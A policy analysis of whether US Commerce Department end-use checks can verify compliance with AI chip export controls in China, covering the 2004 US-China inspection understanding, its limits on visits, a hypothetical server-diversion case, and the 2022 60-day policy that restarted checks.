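# Can Commerce Department End-Use Checks Verify Compliance with Chip Export Rules in China?

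## What end-use checks are and what the chip rules ask them to verify

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company involved in buying American goods, to establish whether the company is genuine and follows US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that regulates exports of "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications, conducts most of these visits. Since October 2022, BIS has required a license for sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and of many of the machines that make them. It can attach conditions to a license. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) calls end-use checks BIS's primary mechanism for finding out whether foreign buyers comply with those conditions. In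 mainland China, a check also needs the consent of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which has a say in when and how it happens.

### What needs a license

Relatively few dual-use exports need a license. Whether one is required depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination country, who will use it and for what. Exporters who need a license apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. They can approve it, deny it or return it without action. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* states, "Export controls are not export bans," and for many items the policy is to weigh each application on its merits. For others there is a "presumption of denial", so an applicant should expect a refusal. A license generally lasts four years. Exporters estimate in advance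 how much they will ship in that time, and many never ship the full amount. A license for 1,000 chips therefore allows up to 1,000 to be shipped but is not evidence that 1,000 arrived.

The chip controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7 of that year. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year after the first controls, BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set new thresholds for a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its computing power per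 unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. BIS began requiring a license for that chip too in 2025 and approved sales of it a few months later. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. Applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

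The controls on chipmaking tools cover certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and equipment for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. BIS has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Some of the tools can make both older and advanced chips, and whether part of this equipment needs a license depends on who uses it and for what. An inspector who finds such a tool in the right factory still has to find out what the factory makes with it.

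For chips, too, the license requirement depends on more than location. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS reaffirmed that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a license for advanced AI chips, even at sites in other countries.

For any computer that needs a license for China, and for other listed goods worth more than $50,000 in total, the exporter must ask the buyer to obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* says the document must identify the importer, exporter, end user and end use, and describe the goods with their quantity and value. A MOFCOM official signs and seals it. Hong Kong is exempt from this requirement. An exporter may apply for a license before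 the statement arrives but may not ship without it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as only one factor in the licensing decision. Because the statement records what the buyer declared before the sale, it cannot show what happened to the goods afterwards.

A truthful statement would also leave open whether the customer has military links, a concern that runs through all the China rules. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology and resources available to its armed forces. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls* says the policy "deliberately blurs and eliminates boundaries" between the defense industry, universities and private companies. Both an American exporter and an inspector may find military links hard to detect, since a company can be a real business with civilian customers and still do work for the army.

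### A check from start to finish

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. A pre-license check takes place while the license application is pending. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts* (2020), officials use it to verify that the prospective buyer is legitimate, reliable, and suited to receive controlled goods. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, when officials check whether the buyer is using the goods as the license and regulations allow and whether it has passed them on to an unauthorized party.

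BIS can also check shipments that were exported without a license. Exporters decide for themselves, from the regulations, whether their goods need a license. If an exporter gets this wrong or lies about it, officials have no application to review, and a post-shipment verification is one of the few ways they might find out.

An end-use check begins with a BIS analyst, called an export compliance specialist, who searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for a transaction that looks risky. BIS issues priorities for these searches every year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which deals with Russia and Belarus but describes the common procedure, reports that analysts do most of the searching by hand, with spreadsheets. One of them looked at transactions 12 months old and another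 went back five years. Analysts select well under 1 percent of exports for checks.

After choosing a transaction, the analyst tries to collect the license with its conditions, the export declaration, an air waybill or invoice, and, if possible, a technical description or photographs of the product. The visiting officer can compare these with the equipment on site. But the analyst is not required to collect them, and an officer who arrives without serial numbers or a parts list can confirm little more than that some equipment is there.

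Before a visit, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and works out a date with the US embassy. Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted abroad, make most visits. BIS had 11 of these officers worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the period covered by the Russia audit. Pairs of special agents from the United States make some visits, as do commercial officers at embassies. The officer goes to the site, asks to see the goods, gathers evidence and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings. The analyst enters the result, and a supervisor in Washington makes the final decision.

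A **favorable** rating closes the matter. It can also help the company later, because BIS considers a buyer's record when it reviews new applications.

An **unfavorable** rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that its license or the rules do not allow. The analyst should put the company on an internal watch list, so that any future application gets closer screening, and open an investigative lead, which can become a criminal or administrative case.

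A check is rated **unverified** when the officer could not complete it. The company may have refused to cooperate, kept the officer out of part of the site, been impossible to find, or failed to account for the goods. The company also goes on the watch list, and the analyst may nominate it for a public list. In one case from the Russia audit, a firm supposedly in Hong Kong did not respond to the request for a check and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended public listing, but the analyst never nominated the firm.

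Of the 676 checks that BIS made in those two years mainly because of Russia and Belarus, 544 ended as favorable, 38 as unfavorable and 94 as unverified. BIS told the auditors that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent ended as unfavorable or unverified. That figure does show that officers don't rate every check favorable, but fewer than 6 percent of the checks found signs of a violation. In most of the unverified checks, the officer could not tell whether there had been one.

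The meaning of "favorable" differs between audits. In the 2020 audit, it meant that BIS considered the company a reliable recipient of American goods. In both 2026 audits, it means that the company is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations. A competent officer can often judge a company's reliability in a day, but establishing how the company is using a particular item takes much more evidence.

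### The two public lists

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy and reliability BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, gives three examples of why a company might be listed: it could not show what became of the goods, officials could not establish that it existed, or its own government's lack of cooperation prevented the check. An honest Chinese company can therefore be listed because of something MOFCOM did or failed to do. A company usually comes off the list after BIS completes a check, although BIS may accept other proof if the host government is preventing one.

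Before shipping goods that need no license to a listed company, an exporter must get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks on any transaction from the past five years. Advanced AI chips bound for China need a license anyway, so for them the listing mainly affects how officials treat the next license application.

The Entity List is harsher than the Unverified List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it for parties it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Exports to a listed party generally need a license whatever the item, and for most listed parties officials presume denial. By the end of 2023 the list held 787 entities in China, up from 218 in 2018. Since 2008, BIS has cited obstructing an end-use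 check as an example of conduct that can put a company on the list. BIS can also move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if 60 days pass without a completed check, Export Compliance Daily reports. BIS can take these steps without proving that anyone diverted anything, which is a real strength of the system because a company with something to hide cannot simply refuse a visit and keep buying.

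### Four questions inside "compliance"

When officials say that a check verifies compliance, they are running together several things that an officer would have to establish in different ways:

1. Is the buyer genuine?
2. Is the chip where it should be?
3. Who is using it?
4. What are they using it for?

For most goods, the first three questions are nearly the same. The regulations define the end user as the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. That definition fits a factory with a machine tool well enough, but it fits AI chips badly because a data center's owner can rent out its chips over a network. The company that took delivery may never have met the people doing the computing. The three questions can then have different answers, and answering one may do little to help answer the next.

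In a hypothetical case, a Chinese cloud company called Lakeside applies for a license to buy 1,000 AI chips. It says it will install them in its own data center and rent them to civilian customers. The chips come eight to a server, so there are 125 servers.

An officer who visits before BIS decides can learn a fair amount about the first question. The officer can check whether Lakeside has an office, staff, existing customers and a building with room for the equipment. Servers of this kind draw about 10 kilowatts each, so the site needs well over a megawatt of power, and a lack of it would be a bad sign. A shell company would have trouble passing these checks. A tour would not reveal hidden owners or a quiet contract with a military institute, so BIS depends on records and intelligence to find those.

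Suppose BIS grants the license, the chips arrive, and the officer comes back for a day. The officer can easily count 125 servers, but confirming that they hold the right chips takes longer, because someone has to open the machines or read out serial numbers and compare them with the exporter's records. The officer might manage to check 20 servers that way. If Lakeside had sold 12 servers and put lookalikes in their place, a random sample of 20 would include at least one fake about 89 percent of the time. If it had sold only one, the chance would be 16 percent. So a one-day visit can be a good test for large-scale diversion, as long as the officer picks the servers, can reach all of them, and has the serial numbers.

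However, it is a test only for that day. Lakeside knew the date beforehand, and the officer sees the servers on one day out of about 1,460 in their four years of service. Lakeside could move them out the following week, or could have brought them back for the visit. Faking the second answer does take some effort, since Lakeside must have the servers, or convincing copies, in the hall when the officer arrives.

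On the third question, the officer depends on what Lakeside chooses to hand over. Lakeside can provide a customer list, contracts and perhaps access logs, which the officer can check for names on the Entity List. That would catch a careless company but miss a customer who had signed up through an innocent-looking intermediary, and inspecting the servers themselves would not reveal that customer. To do better, the officer would need usage records that Lakeside could not edit and time to trace the customers behind them.

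The fourth question is harder still. The uses that worry the US government include military planning and logistics, electronic warfare and facial recognition for surveillance. An officer can see that a machine tool is cutting missile parts, but a rack of AI servers looks the same whether it is running a translation model or a targeting system, and the job may change within hours. Unless the site itself is suspicious, such as a data center inside a military compound, the officer has to rely on Lakeside's own description of what its customers do.

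## The 2004 US-China understanding on inspection visits

End-use checks in mainland China follow procedures that the US Commerce Department and MOFCOM agreed on in April 2004. US officials call the arrangement the End-Use Visit Understanding. Neither government has published the text, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from a single congressional report. For a buyer like Lakeside, the terms determine how late an officer can visit and how much warning the company gets.

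### How it came about

American officials had sought inspection visits since roughly the early 1980s, but the first took place only after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. About two years later, when the Commerce Department announced its 100th check in China, its head of export enforcement, Amanda DeBusk, said that reaching an agreement had taken "over 15 years and a number of Administrations". Most of the hundred checks concerned high-performance computers. The defense act for fiscal year 1998 had restricted exports of these machines to China and other countries, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. The computers posed an early version of the problem that AI chips pose now, because a visitor could not tell by looking at one whether it was used to forecast the weather or model a weapon.

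The best public account of these early checks is *Export Controls* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. China required the Americans to follow a set procedure for each check and, according to Commerce officials, capped the number per year. Hong Kong and Russia's government did not ask for notice of checks, and India had begun to open sites that it used to keep closed. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for 14 countries that GAO considered of concern, including 2,644 for China. It made post-shipment checks on 428 of these licenses, or about 6 percent.

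Some of the weaknesses GAO found were unrelated to China's rules. Officials gave 62 of those 428 checks a favorable rating without having seen the goods. Nine of the 25 companies that GAO contacted in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said that the visiting officials had neither asked about license conditions nor tried to verify them. Even under the old rules, a visit could settle a technical question if the visitors had the right expertise and prepared. In February 2003 a team of government engineers spent a day studying a set of chipmaking tools, then examined the tools in China and concluded that the buyer was complying with its license.

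By September 2003 the two governments were negotiating a new arrangement, and a MOFCOM official told GAO that it would widen the range of goods open to checks. In April 2004 Kenneth Juster, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, and a Chinese vice minister of commerce set out the understanding in an exchange of letters.

### What it opened up

In a fact sheet for trade talks that month, *The U.S.-China JCCT*, American officials presented the understanding as a way to allow more high-technology exports. They said it set procedures for visits and gave the two sides a way to consult about problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security was already approving more export licenses for China than for any other country. In fiscal year 2004 it approved 1,336 licenses for China, worth $528 million.

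In October 2004 Juster told reporters that American teams were making their visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion, according to the State Department information service's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In a speech at the same event, he said of end-use checks in general that the United States can be more flexible in licensing exports to countries that give inspectors access, but not to countries where access is missing or too difficult. Six months of visits on a schedule both governments had agreed to showed that China was letting the visits happen, which it had often not done before, but they were a weak test of whether anyone was diverting goods.

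The Commerce Department's inspector general was more critical in a March 2006 review, which the Offices of Inspector General (2007) of six agencies later published with their own reviews. The review found that the understanding had let BIS check a wider range of licensed goods. However, China had at times slowed its cooperation since signing, some of the terms were "somewhat restrictive", and pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications were both missing their deadlines. The details are in a classified appendix.

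In *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006), BIS then proposed requiring a MOFCOM end-user certificate, the forerunner of today's end-user statement, for any licensed goods worth more than $5,000, a tenth of today's threshold. Exporters had previously needed one only for goods controlled for national security reasons. BIS expected the change to help it carry out checks under the understanding, probably because the certificate puts MOFCOM's seal on the buyer's name and declared use, so MOFCOM could hardly claim later to know nothing about the transaction.

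The same proposal also included a more ambitious validated end-user program. A Chinese company that could show a record of purely civilian work would receive certain goods without individual licenses if it opened its site and records to US officials. BIS adopted the program in June 2007, and China objected to the on-site audits from the start. According to *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, a China Business Review article by two trade lawyers, the dispute in effect suspended the program, and BIS reportedly stopped taking applications in mid-2008. In early 2009 MOFCOM agreed to audits on the condition that it arrange and watch them. BIS approved another Chinese company that April, but when the lawyers wrote, apparently later in 2009, no audit seemed to have taken place.

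The program also had critics in Washington. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Lowering U.S. Controls on Militarily Useful Exports to China* (2008) attacked it early on, and the group told Congress that two of the first five approved companies had ties to the Chinese military. If that was right, BIS had misjudged some of the companies it trusted most, at a time when it could not visit them. The obstacle to visits was the Chinese government's objection, since the companies themselves had volunteered for inspection to get easier access to American goods.

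### The terms as a House committee reported them

The fullest description of the understanding is in a review of BIS published in December 2023 by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Michael McCaul. The majority's staff had interviewed current and former officials and obtained government data. Steve Coonen had given Congress some of the same details that July in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* (2023). He had been the Pentagon's lead adviser on exports and technology security policy toward China, and had resigned in protest at the exports the government was allowing. The review quotes him on the understanding and describes it in very similar words, so the two accounts may not be independent.

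| What the committee reported | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| China allows only one full-time export control officer to make checks | The inspector general found one officer in Beijing in 2006, without publicly mentioning a cap |
| US officials must request a check within 180 days of shipment; elsewhere they have up to five years | Coonen gave the same numbers; the inspector general confirmed that a deadline runs from shipment, but not its length |
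| China must accept each request | GAO described Chinese control over checks before 2004, and the inspector general described slowdowns afterwards |
| More than 100 days can pass between the request and the visit | The inspector general found checks running late in 2006; the figure itself rests on the committee's data |

The committee is therefore the only source for the cap on officers and the 100-day figure. The 180-day limit has somewhat better support, and Chinese control over access is well established.

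The committee is inconsistent about the number of officers. It gives the limit as one, but on the same page it attributes the checks of 2016 to 2021 to "two export control officers in China". The most likely explanation is that the second figure includes an officer in Hong Kong, which would make the two statements consistent. The inspector general reported that in 2006 BIS had one officer in Beijing and another in Hong Kong, where the local authorities did not restrict checks.

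This describes the position in December 2023. Because the text is secret, the two governments could have changed the terms without announcing it, and it is unclear whether they had done so by late 2026, but the visits still require China's consent.

### What the terms do to the evidence

The wait between request and visit weakens the checks most. An officer who arrives unannounced finds out where the goods are, but if the company has known the date for weeks, the officer learns only whether it could get the goods there by then, which is much easier than keeping them there all along.

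In the earlier example, Lakeside has sold 12 of its 125 servers and replaced them with lookalikes, and an officer who checks 20 at random has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one fake. With 100 days' notice of the visit, Lakeside might be able to borrow back some of the servers it sold. If it borrows back six, the officer's chance falls to 66 percent. If it borrows back eleven, the chance is 16 percent, and if it borrows back all twelve, the chance is zero.

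Whether Lakeside can do this depends on where the servers went. A sister company across town might lend them for a week, but a buyer in Russia probably would not, nor would a military institute that had built them into a larger system. A visit with long notice is therefore still a fair test for diversion that is hard to reverse, but a poor one for equipment that friendly companies pass back and forth, a kind of sharing that military-civil fusion encourages. Long notice makes document checks even less reliable, because a company with three months to prepare can doctor its customer list without the trucks and technicians needed to move racks of servers.

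The committee argued that checks should ideally happen within 24 hours of a request. Its staff wrote that the process can take more than 100 days but gave no average, so 100 days isn't necessarily the usual wait. But even a two-week wait would give Lakeside enough time for most of what it needs to do.

The 180-day limit restricts how long a buyer has to worry about a visit. If an officer asks on the last permitted day and then waits 100 days, the visit takes place about nine months after shipment, when AI servers can still run for years. The 180 days start at shipment, so some of them can pass before the buyer switches the servers on, while they are at sea or waiting for a building with enough power. An officer who visits before then learns little about how the servers are used, and in 2006 BIS had a separate rating, "not-conclusive", for cases such as a visit to equipment that was not yet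 in use.

BIS has missed this deadline through its own mistakes. The inspector general found five licenses for China on which licensing officers had recorded the post-shipment verification requirement in the wrong part of the database. Exporters had sent in shipping papers for three of them, but the deadline had passed by the time those papers reached the analysts who request visits. BIS could no longer determine whether the buyers had diverted the goods.

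The limit may matter less for a regular customer. If each shipment starts a new 180-day period, as the committee's wording suggests, a company that keeps buying stays open to visits, and an officer who comes about the third shipment can at least ask about the first. But a company that has bought all it wants, or that expects BIS to refuse its next application, has little to lose after the sixth month.

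The need for Chinese consent matters mainly because it can bias the results as a group. MOFCOM can agree quickly to visits at companies with nothing to hide and slowly to others. The companies checked would then look better than Chinese buyers in general, and BIS could not measure the difference. MOFCOM officials also accompany the visits, as they did when the inspector general's staff went on a visit to a company in Guangzhou in 2005. Their presence may help the officer get in, because a company that would turn away a foreign official is unlikely to turn away its own ministry. But an employee who wanted to report something would have to do it in front of Chinese officials.

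BIS relied on a single officer in Beijing, and the inspector general found two gaps of about three months in the post, one in 2001 and one that began in September 2004, five months after the understanding. Commercial staff at the embassy made the checks in the meantime. Elsewhere, BIS can send pairs of special agents from the United States to work through a backlog. In the second half of 2003, it sent such teams to India twice and to Hong Kong once, and each trip produced about 40 checks. The inspector general thought the terms of the understanding might make such trips difficult in China.

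### Fifty-five checks a year

In mainland China, BIS did only slightly more checks in a year than on one of those trips. It averaged 55 checks a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the committee, against roughly 4,000 active licenses, or about one check for every 73 licenses.

The percentage probably understates coverage, because it compares one year's checks with licenses that last about four years. If the number of active four-year licenses holds steady at 4,000, about 1,000 new ones are issued each year. If every check went to a different license, 55 checks a year would cover about 5.5 percent of licenses before they expired, close to the 6 percent that GAO calculated for countries of concern in 2000 to 2002. The average also probably includes part of the halt in checks that ended in October 2022, so a normal year may have had more checks.

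Other considerations lower the estimate. Some of the 55 must have been pre-license checks, which do not show where goods ended up. If the committee's two officers include the one in Hong Kong, some of the checks may have taken place there, which would lower the mainland figure further.

BIS tries to pick the riskiest buyers, and a low rate would matter less if it always succeeded. Tax authorities deter a good deal of cheating by auditing only a small share of returns, but they choose whom to audit and when, and can go back several years. Under the understanding, BIS can choose whom to ask about, but it has to ask within six months and then wait for an answer.

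### Other ways to check a buyer

Visits were meant to be used alongside other information about Chinese companies, but China has been closing off some of the records that BIS and exporters use. The committee reported that Chinese authorities restricted or cut off foreign access to company registration databases in 2023, and that Beijing had shut off many open databases in response to American think tanks' work on export controls.

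The authorities also acted against organizations that do such research professionally. In March 2023 they raided the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates business partners for its clients, detained five local employees and closed its operations in China. They also raided Verité, an American nonprofit that investigates labor conditions.

These measures hurt exporters first, because BIS expects them to know their customers. Coonen asked why American companies should be able to do this when US intelligence agencies struggle to trace links between Chinese businesses and the army. The loss of corporate records also makes BIS rely more on visits, while making those visits harder to prepare and less useful. An officer who knows from the company register that Lakeside shares a director with a missile institute can ask about it and look for the institute's name in the customer records.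 Without that lead, the officer sees only a data center with a plausible business.

### Renegotiate or restrict

Coonen argues that the understanding "does more to invite diversion than to dissuade it". A buyer knows that no American can ask to see the goods after 180 days, and so knows how long to wait. In this view, more money for BIS would not help, because it cannot pay for visits that the terms rule out. As evidence, Coonen cited American technology in the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, American parts that went from China to Iran and ended up in drones attacking Ukraine, and American software that helped China's hypersonic weapons program.

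These cases are good evidence that diversion happens, but they do little to show that the understanding causes it. By Coonen's own account, the software needed no license, so a check on a licensed export would not have caught its diversion. A buyer who plans to divert goods would also find it even easier without any visits. The understanding would be worse than nothing only if it led American officials to approve exports they would otherwise refuse.

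That is possible, and the 2004 record gives it some support, since US officials said they expected the understanding to increase exports. But Commerce officials told GAO that post-shipment check results mattered less in licensing decisions than tips from industry or information from other agencies. One senior official described an unfavorable result as the opinion of two individuals. If licensing officials gave the results so little weight, it is hard to believe that many approvals depended on them. They may still have been reassured that checks existed.

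Coonen is partly right about money. If the cap is as the committee described it, a larger budget cannot add a second full-time officer in Beijing. But it can pay for engineers to brief the officer, for serial numbers and parts lists, and for a database that would have kept track of the three checks lost in 2006.

The committee recommended that Commerce either renegotiate the understanding or restrict exports to China more tightly. Coonen had already urged Congress to require a renegotiation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). Coonen later proposed denying most dual-use exports to China until the renegotiation succeeded.

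If the two sides reopened the text, the United States would need to change both the notice period and the deadline. Five years of access with 100 days' notice would require Lakeside to keep its servers where it could retrieve them for longer, but it could still gather them before each visit. One day's notice with the present deadline would provide good evidence for the first six months and none afterwards.

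The argument for keeping even a poor arrangement dates to a December 2003 letter from Commerce to GAO. Commerce argued that a post-shipment check is an effective way to confirm that an item reached the stated buyer for the stated use, though it is valid only for one point in time and cannot guarantee later compliance. It added that a check can also reveal what kind of customer BIS is dealing with. Commerce had recently refused a license because a check had found the buyer illegally sending crime-control equipment on to China. GAO answered that Commerce's own guidance described the checks as the first line of defense after export, a larger role than Commerce had given them in the letter.

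Commerce's modest description seems right, and if it is, limited access is better than none. Inspectors can use it to find a fake company or a large shipment that is permanently missing. But limited access does not justify approving a sale when the main danger is what the buyer does in the second or third year, as is much of the danger with AI chips.

The other reply to the committee is that China does not have to agree to anything more. American officials have no authority to inspect buildings in China, and the first agreement took more than 15 years. The committee also weakened its own case for talks by doubting elsewhere in the report that the United States could trust any end-use agreement with China, and by calling for a policy of denying all exports to China of goods controlled for national security reasons. China has little reason to let in more inspectors if it expects to be refused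 the goods anyway.

The main advantage of restricting exports is that it does not depend on Chinese consent. The committee put licensed exports to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1 percent of all American exports there, and concluded that the United States could easily do without them. Although the total is small, some of the goods, including advanced chips, are hard for China to replace. Refusing sales also ends the checks that go with them. This is a loss only if the buyer gets the goods through a smuggler, because no officer then has a reason to visit.

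How much China would concede probably depends on how much it wants what the United States offers. It accepted the 2004 terms when the United States was promising more high-technology trade. It accepted audits of validated end-users, with MOFCOM in charge, after BIS had stopped taking applications. The halt in checks ended in October 2022, also after American pressure.

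## The halt in checks before October 2022 and the 60-day policy that ended it

According to American officials, China did not schedule any end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022. On October 7 of that year, BIS announced that it would restrict trade with companies whose governments kept inspectors away, and within about two months Chinese companies were passing checks again. This is the best evidence that US pressure can get American officers into Chinese companies.

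Kurland (2024), then the senior career official in export enforcement at BIS, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that before the policy China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years". The House committee's average of 55 checks a year is based on roughly 330 checks. If the halt began by October 2020, all of them must have taken place in less than five years, at about 70 a year.

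The halt may not have been complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the rule that accompanied the new policy, also removed nine Chinese organizations from the list because BIS had been able to verify that they were legitimate. Seven of the nine had been added only that February, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Either BIS accepted proof other than a visit, or a few visits had already taken place. BIS later used milder language, describing "lengthy scheduling delays" in *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

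BIS had already tried using the Unverified List alone. In February 2022 it added 33 Chinese entities to the list, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*. Seven came off by October, but the officials said regular visits did not resume.

### Two deadlines of 60 days

Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, set out the new procedure in a memorandum to staff. Checks were to be "scheduled and conducted promptly", in a phrase that Edwards (2022), in *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments*, quotes from it. The fullest summary is in Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022). The steps are:

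1. BIS asks the foreign government to arrange a check, which starts a 60-day clock.
2. If the 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
3. If the government's refusal is the reason for the listing, a second 60-day clock starts on the day the company joins the list. If that also runs out, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.
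4. If officers complete a check and the result is favorable, BIS begins the process of taking the company off the list.

An unlisted company could therefore reach the Entity List a little over four months after a request. For companies already on the Unverified List because of their government, the second 60-day period started on October 7, 2022, so their deadline was December 6. BIS can extend a deadline if it decides the government has a good excuse.

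The deadlines start the listing process but do not guarantee that a company will be listed. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies go on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

The policy also needed a legal basis, because a company could now be added to the Entity List without having done anything wrong. The existing rules covered companies that obstructed a check themselves. In the October rule, BIS added a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" as a possible ground for listing. BIS argued that if it cannot check a company, it cannot resolve its concerns about diversion, so the company may pose a significant risk no matter who prevented the visit.

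### Who pays for a refusal

Until then, MOFCOM could ignore a request with little consequence for anyone in China. A company that had diverted goods benefited when the ministry ignored a request, because no officer would visit and the company could often keep buying. Under the policy, the company suffered the consequences of an ignored request, so it had a reason to press the government to allow a visit.

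The restrictions tighten at each step. A company on the Unverified List loses access to license exceptions, which allow some controlled goods to ship without an individual license. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Hull, 2023) gives the example of replacement parts for equipment a company already owns. Its suppliers also have to file an electronic record of every physical shipment. A company on the Entity List could expect to lose access to most American goods.

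The 31 Chinese organizations that BIS added to the Unverified List on October 7 included some with influence at home, among them Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a major memory chip maker, the engine maker Guangxi Yuchai, and three universities. Complaints from organizations like these are harder for a ministry to ignore than letters from the American embassy.

Innocent companies had good reason to object. Akin Gump noted that BIS had not disclosed which listings were due to a government's refusal, so a listed company might not know whether its second 60-day period had begun. Kurland later told the Senate that BIS had listed 31 parties in China "for failure to schedule timely end-use checks". He dated the listings to 2023, perhaps counting by the federal fiscal year, but these were almost certainly the 31 parties listed in October 2022. If so, BIS was penalizing all of them for delays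 that may have been entirely MOFCOM's fault.

This unfairness also makes the policy work. An honest company has the most to gain from a visit, so it will push hardest for one. For a dishonest company, refusal now has much the same consequences as a failed check. Its best remaining option is to let the officer in and try to fool them, which is harder and riskier than relying on MOFCOM to block the visit.

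### Visits resume

On December 6, the day the first deadline expired, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the bureau had seen a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, he cautioned that BIS had seen such changes before and that what mattered was how long this one lasted.

Ten days later BIS took 26 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after successful checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023. All or most of these had probably been on the list since October 2022 or earlier, so their second deadline would have passed eight months before. Either BIS was slow to process the results or it gave MOFCOM extra time.

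Axelrod told the Senate Banking Committee in spring 2023 that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*. By January 2024 the figure was more than 130, which Kurland described as the total for the first year of the policy. Caixin Global's *U.S. Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024) reports that Axelrod gave the same number for the whole period since October 2022, by then almost 16 months.

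Whether the faster pace lasted depends on how long the next 40 checks took. BIS conducted the first 90 at a rate of about 13 a month. If the next 40 took five months, the rate fell to eight a month, still well above the pace before the halt. If they took eight months, it fell to five a month, or 60 a year, slightly below the old pace. Some slowdown was likely either way, because BIS had a backlog to clear at the start.

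Kurland's testimony lists two export control officers, who make the visits, in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. The second officer that the House committee counted was therefore probably in Beijing. If so, either China had relaxed the reported cap of one officer or the cap applied more narrowly than the committee thought.

### What officials did not report

None of these officials said how many checks the companies passed. Estevez declined to discuss results, and Kurland gave only the total. BIS rates every check, so it should have the figures.

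BIS removed 53 Chinese parties from the Unverified List in December 2022 and August 2023, so at least that many apparently satisfied the agency. The results of more than 70 of the 130 checks are unknown. Some may have been favorable checks on companies that were never on the list, and others may have been failures that led to investigations.

The officials did not say how many of the checks concerned chips, but probably few involved advanced AI chips. The organizations listed in October 2022 include makers of lasers and optics, testing laboratories and a vaccine producer, but no well-known cloud company. The 27 cleared in August 2023 worked mainly in fields such as solar power, machinery, electronics, computer science, chemistry and biotechnology, according to experts cited by China Daily (2023).

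There were also few licensed AI chips in China to inspect. Officials reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, and Nvidia's A800 and H800 needed no license until late 2023, so officers had no license conditions to verify for those chips. The 60-day policy therefore succeeded mostly with other goods.

A favorable check does not necessarily protect a company from other restrictions. On the day in December 2022 that BIS removed the 26 Chinese parties, it also moved two chip companies, YMTC and the lithography machine maker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, from the Unverified List to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) gave the net number of Chinese parties leaving the agency's lists as 25 and attributed the two Entity Listings to reasons unrelated to a prevented check. However, the rule that added the two companies,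 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), took only one company off the Unverified List. The numbers imply that the other was among the 26 that BIS had just cleared. BIS had apparently satisfied itself that this company was a genuine buyer and restricted it anyway.

### Pressure or "mutual respect"

BIS says the policy "led directly" to the new visits. The timing supports this, since listing companies in February 2022 had not brought back regular visits and the main addition in October was the threat of the Entity List. Hull, who had run BIS as acting under secretary, welcomed the policy as a more aggressive way to deal with governments that blocked checks.

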